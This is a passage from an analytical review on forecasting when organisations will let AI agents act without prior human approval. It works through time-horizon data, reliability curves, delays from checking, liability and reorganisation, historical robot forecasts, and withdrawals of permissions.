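AI could also do some of the work that slows its own adoption. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) set out the argument that very capable systems might adapt to each organisation, solve their own deployment problems and learn on the job. For support they cite a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which partial automation of research speeds up further automation. Language models drafted this RAND review and researchers checked it.

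Davidson, though, describes the model as mainly about AI replacing human researchers. It explains how AI could improve quickly, but someone still has to show that faster research leads to faster adoption in a warehouse office.

Agents could do some of the wholesaler's preparation. Suppose the firm needs a year before its agent can pay small invoices. It spends eight months cleaning up supplier records and connecting software, and four waiting for the bank, the auditor and the next annual budget. If agents do the first part in one month, the firm is ready in five months instead of twelve, but even if they do it instantly, the firm still has to wait four months.

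Waiting for evidence can take even longer. The wholesaler needs 19 years to collect a clean record on changes of bank details, and a cleverer agent wouldn't shorten that, because suppliers wouldn't change banks any more often.

### Two clocks

METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. The share of American firms using AI in the Census Bureau's survey rose from about 17% to 25% in the year to December 2026. These growth rates aren't directly comparable, because a share can't exceed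 100% and a time horizon has no limit, but firms' adoption plainly isn't keeping pace with the models.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions behind METR's chart and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is only about four months of progress at the current pace. But a tenfold increase may not be equally hard at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

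Even METR's staff struggle to predict time horizons. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March a model had reached about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought the guess much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the January guess, but METR had added harder tasks in the meantime.

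Real work seems to be harder than METR's tasks. In October, OpenAI's agents finished without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. It estimates that the horizons derived from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The internal horizons are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). Naam acknowledges the objection that some of the tasks employees assign may be impossible, which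 would make the agents look worse than they are.

### Why success half the time does not earn a permission

An agent that succeeds half the time can be very useful. Suppose a task takes an engineer 27 hours and checking the agent's attempt takes three. The agent needs two attempts on average, so the engineer spends six hours instead of 27. This saving depends on the check, because half of the agent's work would be wrong if the firm released it unreviewed. By comparison, the wholesaler should stop checking ordinary invoices only when fewer than 0.75% of payments are wrong.

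METR's method assumes that an agent's odds of success fall smoothly as tasks get longer. If *H* is the 50% horizon, the odds of failure on a task of length *L* are

(*L* / *H*)^*k*,

where *k* describes how quickly reliability falls. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, and suppose its 80% horizon is five hours. Then *k* is about 0.82, and the rest of the curve follows.

| Required success rate | Longest task the agent can do that reliably |
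|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours |
| 95% | 45 minutes |
| 99.25% | 4 minutes |

The time in the last row is almost 400 times shorter than in the first, a difference of between eight and nine doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, an agent would reach 99.25% reliability on a given task about two and a half years after it first succeeded half the time. The five-hour figure is invented, and the curve can't be trusted this far from the data used to fit it. If real work is as much harder as Naam thinks, the wait would be longer. Still, the calculation shows that part of what looks like slow adoption is agents still becoming reliable, which supports Patel.

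Results from METR's newer tasks also support him. METR asked models to design tests of AI that its researchers could use, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best recent models came close to the required standard, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

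### Competition and war

Competition can make firms and governments grant permissions sooner, because it makes waiting for a person expensive. If the delay costs *w* for each action, the rule for when a check pays, *pL* > *c*, becomes

*pL* > *c* + *w*.

At a 1% error rate, the wholesaler's $15 check prevents $20 of losses on average. If holding up the payment also cost $10, the firm should stop checking, even though the agent had not improved. For the wholesaler, the loss from delay, *w*, is almost zero. In share trading it can be most of the profit, and in war it can be soldiers' lives.

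Navies let machines fire without human approval of each shot long before AI agents existed. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has used since 1980, can detect and shoot at incoming missiles by itself once the crew switches it to automatic. The gun has a narrow job, and a sailor who had to approve each shot would often be too late.

Choosing targets on land is a much broader task. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, American forces used Maven, an AI targeting system built by the software company Palantir. Newsweek reported that it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A person formally approved each strike, which is action after approval (level 2), but critics doubt how much control those people had.

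A thousand strikes a day is one every 86 seconds, but each target could have had a longer review because many teams can work in parallel. Fifty teams would have had over an hour per target, and five would have had about seven minutes. The important facts are how much of the evidence each team could inspect and how often it rejected a target, and the military hasn't published either.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. The system reportedly used Anthropic's Claude, but Amodei said in June that he didn't know what part, if any, it had played in the strike. Outdated intelligence can also mislead officers who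 don't use AI, so the strike alone doesn't prove that software had taken control of the decision.

The review rule also shows why military permissions could spread faster than is safe. Waiting for review hurts the side that is shooting, while much of the harm from a mistake falls on civilians on the other side. A commander who gives those civilians' deaths too little weight will drop a check that is worth the delay.

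### Which observations would separate the sides

Sarma and colleagues call this disagreement the "diffusion crux" and separate it from disagreements about whether current methods can reach human-level AI and how fast AI would improve after that. Someone can therefore expect very capable AI within a few years and still expect its economic effects to take decades.

Sarma and colleagues also cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. They say the later date requires deployment as well as ability, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. The 69-year gap is therefore better evidence of how much question wording affects answers than of a diffusion lag.

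The review concludes that current data may not settle whether past lags are a guide to AI. Chatbots spread at record speed, which suggests low barriers, but research in Denmark found almost no effect on the labour market up to early 2024. AI may be slow to integrate, or firms may still be in the early part of a J-curve, where productivity dips before it rises. People's own reports are also a poor guide. In a METR experiment with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

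Permissions make the question easier to test, because researchers can ask it about one kind of action at a time.

| Observation | If ability is the limit | If organisations are the limit | If AI speeds its own adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long firms wait once an agent is reliable enough at a task | A few months | Years | Less with each new generation of models |
| The same agent at new and old firms | Both grant the permission at about the same time | New firms grant it much earlier | Old firms catch up quickly |
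| Setup work by the firm's own staff | Small throughout | Large, and falls slowly | Large at first, then falls quickly |

The second row has the most evidence so far, and that evidence favours organisations. Anthropic's engineers handed most of their code-writing to Claude in under two years, while most large companies in McKinsey's survey were not expanding their use of coding agents beyond trials. But Anthropic makes the tool, so a fairer test would compare ordinary start-ups with older companies in the same business.

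The first row would be the most informative, but someone would have to measure an agent's error rate on the firm's own work and then record when the firm stops approving each action. This may be easiest to observe at OpenAI. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's agents reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. People there still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. If people keep making those decisions after agents can make them equally well, the agents' ability can't be the reason. OpenAI might still have a good reason, since a wrong decision to release a system could harm people far outside the company.

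## Building a forecast for each kind of permission

Nobody has yet measured how long firms wait to give an agent a permission once it is reliable enough at the task, so forecasters have to estimate the wait from its parts. A firm has to check the agent's work, find out who will pay for its mistakes, and reorganise the work around it. The forecast date for the permission is the date the agent becomes reliable enough plus the time these three jobs take, which is shorter if the firm can do them at the same time.

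### Delays side by side and in sequence

Suppose an invoice agent becomes reliable enough at the start of 2029. The wholesaler then needs one year to build up a record of checked payments, three years to settle liability with its bank, vendor and insurer, and four years to sort out its supplier records and procedures. If it does all three at once, it is ready at the start of 2033. If each job has to wait for the one before, it is ready at the start of 2037.

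The order also determines how much time a breakthrough saves. Suppose a vendor makes the year of checking unnecessary. The wholesaler gains a year if its jobs run in sequence, but nothing if they run side by side, because the reorganisation still takes four years. The reorganisation is then the binding bottleneck, the only obstacle whose removal would bring the permission sooner. Even removing it would save only one year, since liability takes three.

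Few firms fit either case exactly. The wholesaler can tidy its supplier records while the clerk checks payments, but an insurer may want the results of those checks before it quotes a price. Checking and liability then take a total of four years, the reorganisation takes four years alongside them, and the permission still arrives in 2033. If the wholesaler also can't test the agent until its records are clean, then reorganisation, checking and liability have to happen one after another, and the total is eight years again. A firm can also start early. If the wholesaler begins cleaning its records in 2027, half of the reorganisation will be done when the agent becomes good enough.

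### Ranges instead of single numbers

Nobody knows these delays to the year. Suppose checking takes between six and eighteen months, liability between one and five years, and reorganisation between two and six, with every value in each range equally likely, so the averages are the same as before. Suppose also that the agent could become reliable enough at any time from the start of 2027 to the start of 2031. The table gives the period in which the permission has an 80% chance of being granted.

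| What is uncertain | Delays side by side | Delays in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Start of 2033 | Start of 2037 |
| The three delays | Late 2031 to mid-2034 | Late 2034 to early 2039 |
| The delays and the date the agent is reliable enough | Early 2031 to early 2035 | Mid-2034 to mid-2039 |

If the delays run in parallel, the period grows from under three years to four once the reliability date is also uncertain. If they run in sequence, it grows from about four and a half years to just over five. The combined spread is smaller than the sum of the separate spreads because a long delay in one place often coincides with a short one elsewhere.

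This cancelling assumes the delays are unrelated, and they may not be. A cautious firm with old software and a nervous legal department will probably be slow at every stage. If all three delays were long or short together, the 80% period for delays in sequence would be about seven years instead of four and a half.

When delays run side by side, using a range for each one instead of its average also makes the central date slightly later. The last job to finish sets the date, and in this example liability usually takes less time than the reorganisation but sometimes takes more. The average wait is therefore about 4.3 years, although no single job averages more than four.

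### Six permissions

Many forecasts of AI's effects start from exposure scores, which rate how much of an occupation's work AI could do. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared several such scores with actual use and found that they predicted between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations. Clerical and administrative work, which includes paying suppliers, had high scores relative to its use of AI. Use was lowest in personal services and in manual or face-to-face tasks, and Bick and colleagues suggest that liability may hold it back where the work involves care or safety. A forecast for a permission therefore needs more than a rating of what the agent can do.

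| Permission | Ease of checking | Size of a loss | Clarity of liability | Reorganisation | Nearest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy low-risk code changes | Easy where good tests exist | Usually small, if the firm can restore the old version | Clear: mostly the firm's own loss | Moderate | Robots behind fences |
| Refund customers up to $100 | Moderate: fraud shows up later | Small, unless a trick spreads | Clear: the firm pays | Small to moderate | Mortgage approvals |
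| Place share orders for a broker | Easy: market prices | Large, but the broker can cap it | Clear: the broker is responsible | Small | Trading programs |
| Pay suppliers up to $10,000 | Moderate | Medium, and hard to recover from a fraudster | Fairly clear: the payer usually loses | Large | Company-wide business software |
| Renew routine prescriptions | Moderate: doctors can review, but rare harm stays hidden | Severe for the patient | Unsettled | Moderate | The AI eye test |
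| Choose whom to hire | Hard | Large for applicants | Unsettled | Large | Mortgage underwriting, with poorer records |

The next table turns these ratings into dates. Each date is when half of the large American organisations that do the work let an agent do it within set limits, with review afterwards (level 3). The dates illustrate the method, and the inputs are judgements based on the earlier cases. The early end of each range starts from the early reliability date and assumes the shortest delays, all running at the same time. The late end starts from the late reliability date and assumes the longest delays, one after another.

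| Permission | Agent reliable enough | Checking (years) | Liability (years) | Reorganisation (years) | Illustrative range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy low-risk code changes | 2027–2028 | ½–1 | 0–1 | 1–3 | 2028–2033 |
| Refund customers | 2027–2028 | ½–1 | 0–1 | 1–2 | 2028–2032 |
| Place share orders | 2027–2029 | ½–1 | 1 | ½–1 | 2028–2032 |
| Pay suppliers | 2027–2029 | ½–1 | 1–2 | 2–4 | 2029–2036 |
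| Renew prescriptions | 2027–2028 | 1–2 | 3–5 | 1–3 | 2030–2038 |
| Choose whom to hire | 2028–2032 | 2–4 | 3–5 | 2–4 | 2031–2045 |

Permission to prescribe comes late in the forecast mainly because state rules, insurance payments and malpractice cover may take years. Slow payment rules also held back the AI eye test.

The forecast for hiring has the widest range because an employer learns slowly whether it chose well. A new employee's first year gives some evidence, but the employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have done. Freddie Mac could test its mortgage software partly because it already owned loans that its own guidelines would have excluded, and few employers have anything comparable. Rejected applicants can also sue for discrimination.

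Share orders have the shortest delays, but brokers may not want the permission. Ordinary trading programs already split up orders cheaply, so an agent that chooses its own steps has to outperform them by enough to justify the extra supervision.

The ranges apply only to permissions that become routine. A forecaster who thinks there is a 50% chance that employers will never let agents choose staff should halve every probability in the hiring row.

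The early ends of the ranges also assume an optimistic number of firms will start promptly. If about one in twelve large companies now lets agents make some production changes without review, reaching half by the start of 2028 would require a sixfold rise in thirteen months. Mortgage software took about three years to go from a quarter of eligible loans to more than half of the loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought.

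### Robots in 1990

Sarma and colleagues point out that AI forecasting has few resolved forecasts to calibrate on. Such forecasts exist for older technologies. Hunt and Hunt (1983), in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, estimated that American factories had about 7,000 robots and forecast 50,000 to 100,000 by 1990. They also collected forecasts from the robot trade association, two securities analysts, the founder of the leading robot maker, and a panel of manufacturing experts.

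The actual number was about 37,000 in September 1991, according to the Associated Press's *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (1991), and about 158,000 by 2005, according to Assembly's *Robotics Industry Had a Record 2005*. The last column below assumes steady growth between those two counts.

| Forecaster | Robots forecast for 1990 | Multiple of the 1991 count | When the US had that many |
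|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000 to 100,000 | 1.4 to 2.7 | About 1994 to 2001 |
| Robot trade association | 75,000 to 100,000 | 2.0 to 2.7 | About 1998 to 2001 |
| Paul Aron, analyst | 94,000 to 95,000 | 2.5 | About 2001 |
| Laura Conigliaro, analyst | 122,000 | 3.3 | About 2003 |
| Panel of manufacturing experts | 150,000 | 4.1 | About 2005 |
| Joseph Engelberger, robot maker | 150,000 | 4.1 | About 2005 |

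Every forecast was too high, even the low end of Hunt and Hunt's range, which overshot by a third. Hunt and Hunt had set out to correct the hype, including a press estimate that 800,000 people would be making industrial robots in 1990. The surviving American robot makers employed 1,345 people in 1989, according to the U.S. Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry*.

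The expert panel's forecast was among the least accurate, although as many as nine in ten of its members worked for companies that used robots. General Motors planned to go from 302 robots in 1980 to 14,000 in 1990, with nearly two-thirds of them arriving after 1985. That would have been more than a third of all the robots in the country in 1991. But the robot maker GMFanuc lost $90 million in orders from car companies, which blamed slow sales and a shortage of cash.

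The Commerce Department also blamed the limited abilities of early robots, plentiful workers who cost less than a robot, union resistance, and old machinery that robots didn't fit. Most of these obstacles concern money and reorganisation, and a forecaster could have rated them in 1983. Hunt and Hunt listed financial and human limits on how fast factories could change, but still expected the number of robots to grow by 30 to 40% a year. It grew by about 21%. Over eight years, 30% annual growth gives a final count about three-quarters higher than 21% growth does.

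It took roughly twelve years, not eight, to reach the low end of their range. If permission to pay suppliers were delayed in the same proportion, a forecast of mid-2032 made now would come true in about 2035. But adoption can also come sooner than forecast, as it did when programs passed half of American share trading slightly earlier than the industry had expected.

### Firms' own plans

Companies might forecast their own use of AI better than outsiders do. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI and whether they expect to within six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 working paper by Highfill and Samuels, compares those expectations with firms' actual use from 2023 to 2026. Adoption was slower than firms expected at first, then briefly faster, and recently close to what they expected.

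*Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports that firms' plans to use AI came within two percentage points of actual use on average, though accuracy varied greatly between industries. This average makes the plans look like better predictors than they were. The share of firms using AI stayed below about 10% until the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025, so a forecast of no change would rarely have been far off either.

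Firms' forecasts for particular dates are more informative. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that about that share were using it in June. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to use it, and just over 21% did by the second quarter of 2026. However, adoption in finance and professional services grew faster than firms in those industries had expected.

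Firms' plans therefore seem useful for about six months ahead, at least for predicting whether they will use AI at all. Their reasons for adopting it are a weaker guide. Highfill and Samuels also looked at firms that adopted AI between 2016 and 2018, and found no significant relative fall in labour's contribution to growth in industries where firms wanted to automate labour.

Nobody asks firms the same kind of question about permissions. The Census Bureau could ask large companies whether they let AI pay suppliers without prior approval, and whether they expect to in six months. Two or three rounds of the survey would show how far to trust the answers.

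### Forecasts of ability

Forecasters of AI's abilities have recently made the opposite mistake from the robot forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, that he had found with the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The communities behind the proof checker Lean certified the proof the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*,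 2026).

LEAP has also asked about reliability, which is closer to what granting a permission requires. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037.

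The panel also forecast how long the tasks would be by the end of 2026 at the same success rate. The medians were between 3 and 3.5 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. If that horizon has since doubled every 3.6 months, the pace METR measured in November, it passed eight hours around October 2026, more than three years before the experts' median date.

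An 80% success rate is still far too low for paying suppliers. But if experts keep underestimating what agents can do, agents may become reliable enough earlier than the dates in the table, and delays within firms will then make up more of the wait.

### Published forecasts of authority

Few published forecasts cover what agents will be allowed to do. The research firm Gartner (2025) predicted in March that agents would resolve 80% of common customer service issues without human help by 2029. This is the published forecast closest to the refund row, but a company could reach 80% by letting agents answer questions about opening hours while staff still handle every refund.

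In June 2025 Gartner (2025) predicted that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, up from 0% in 2024. This forecast would be hard to mark right or wrong, because an agent that checks an invoice's price, quantity and bank account before paying it could be counted as making one decision or four. In March 2026 Gartner (2026) predicted that at least 80% of governments would use agents to automate routine decisions by 2028. A government could qualify with one agent in one office, so this forecast is mostly about adoption.

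LEAP's questions are easier to score, but most of them don't measure delegated authority. Before November 2025, its experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, up from 4% in 2025, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030*, a prediction market on the same question. A clerk who asks a chatbot to reword a letter adds to that share without giving the chatbot any authority.

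Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a LEAP question that comes much closer to measuring authority: when will self-driving cars account for 20% of American ride-hailing trips? A driverless trip happens only if a regulator and a company both allow it, and the trips can be counted from company records. But the threshold is a share of trips rather than of organisations, so one large company could determine the answer.

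Careless wording can distort the results of even a well-designed survey. LEAP asked its members what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI. The first report wrongly presented the average answers as the probabilities of each scenario. If every member is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" and 70% "moderate", the average answer for "rapid" is 30%, but the forecast probability that the panel as a whole picks it is zero. After critics pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

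Questions on forecasting platforms are usually about what AI can do. One question listed in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* asked when the media would report that OpenAI thinks it has agents that can reliably carry out tasks over several days. In August 2025, the estimate was September 2025. Even a correct forecast would be of little help in predicting when a wholesaler will give such an agent access to its bank account.

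### Permissions that firms take back

Gartner (2026) predicted in May that 40% of enterprises would demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027, after incidents exposed gaps in governance. Gartner uses "autonomous" for agents that act within limits while people review exceptions and logs, which is level 3. The 40% must refer to enterprises that have such agents, since a firm can't demote an agent it never had. Gartner sells advice on governing agents, so it has some reason to stress the danger. But firms do withdraw permissions, and the logistic curve can't represent this because it only rises.

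A simple model can include withdrawals. Suppose that each year 20% of the companies that haven't granted agents a permission do so, while some of those that have granted it withdraw it. The share of companies that allow it stops growing when as many withdraw it as grant it each year.

| Companies with the permission that withdraw it each year | Where the share settles | Years to reach half of all companies |
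|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | About 3 |
| 10% | 67% | About 4 |
| 20% | 50% | Never quite |
| 28% | 42% | Never |

Withdrawals therefore limit the share of companies that grant a permission, even if every company is willing to try it. The 28% row corresponds to Gartner's forecast if 40% of firms with autonomous agents withdraw them between May 2026 and the end of 2027. At that rate, the share can reach half only if more than 28% of the companies not granting the permission start to do so each year. This probably overstates the effect of withdrawals, since a firm that demotes one agent may leave its others unchanged.

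Withdrawals may also come all at once. With 10% of companies withdrawing each year, 55% would have the permission after five years. If half of those companies then withdrew it because of a flaw in a model they shared, the share would fall to about 28% and take more than two years to return to half. The question "When will half of companies let agents pay suppliers?" would have two correct answers, because the share would reach half twice.

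Such a shock is plausible. In LEAP's survey of May and June 2026, forecasters put the chance of a major harm event driven by AI by 2050 at 62%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 4% a year, or a little over one in four within eight years. Many such events would have nothing to do with invoices, but a frightened board or insurer might not distinguish between those that do and those that don't.

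A question about permissions should therefore specify whether the share has to reach half once or stay there, for example in two counts a year apart. It should also keep the dollar limit fixed. A wholesaler that cuts its agent's limit from $10,000 to $500 after a bad payment still lets the agent act alone, but no longer counts towards the $10,000 forecast.
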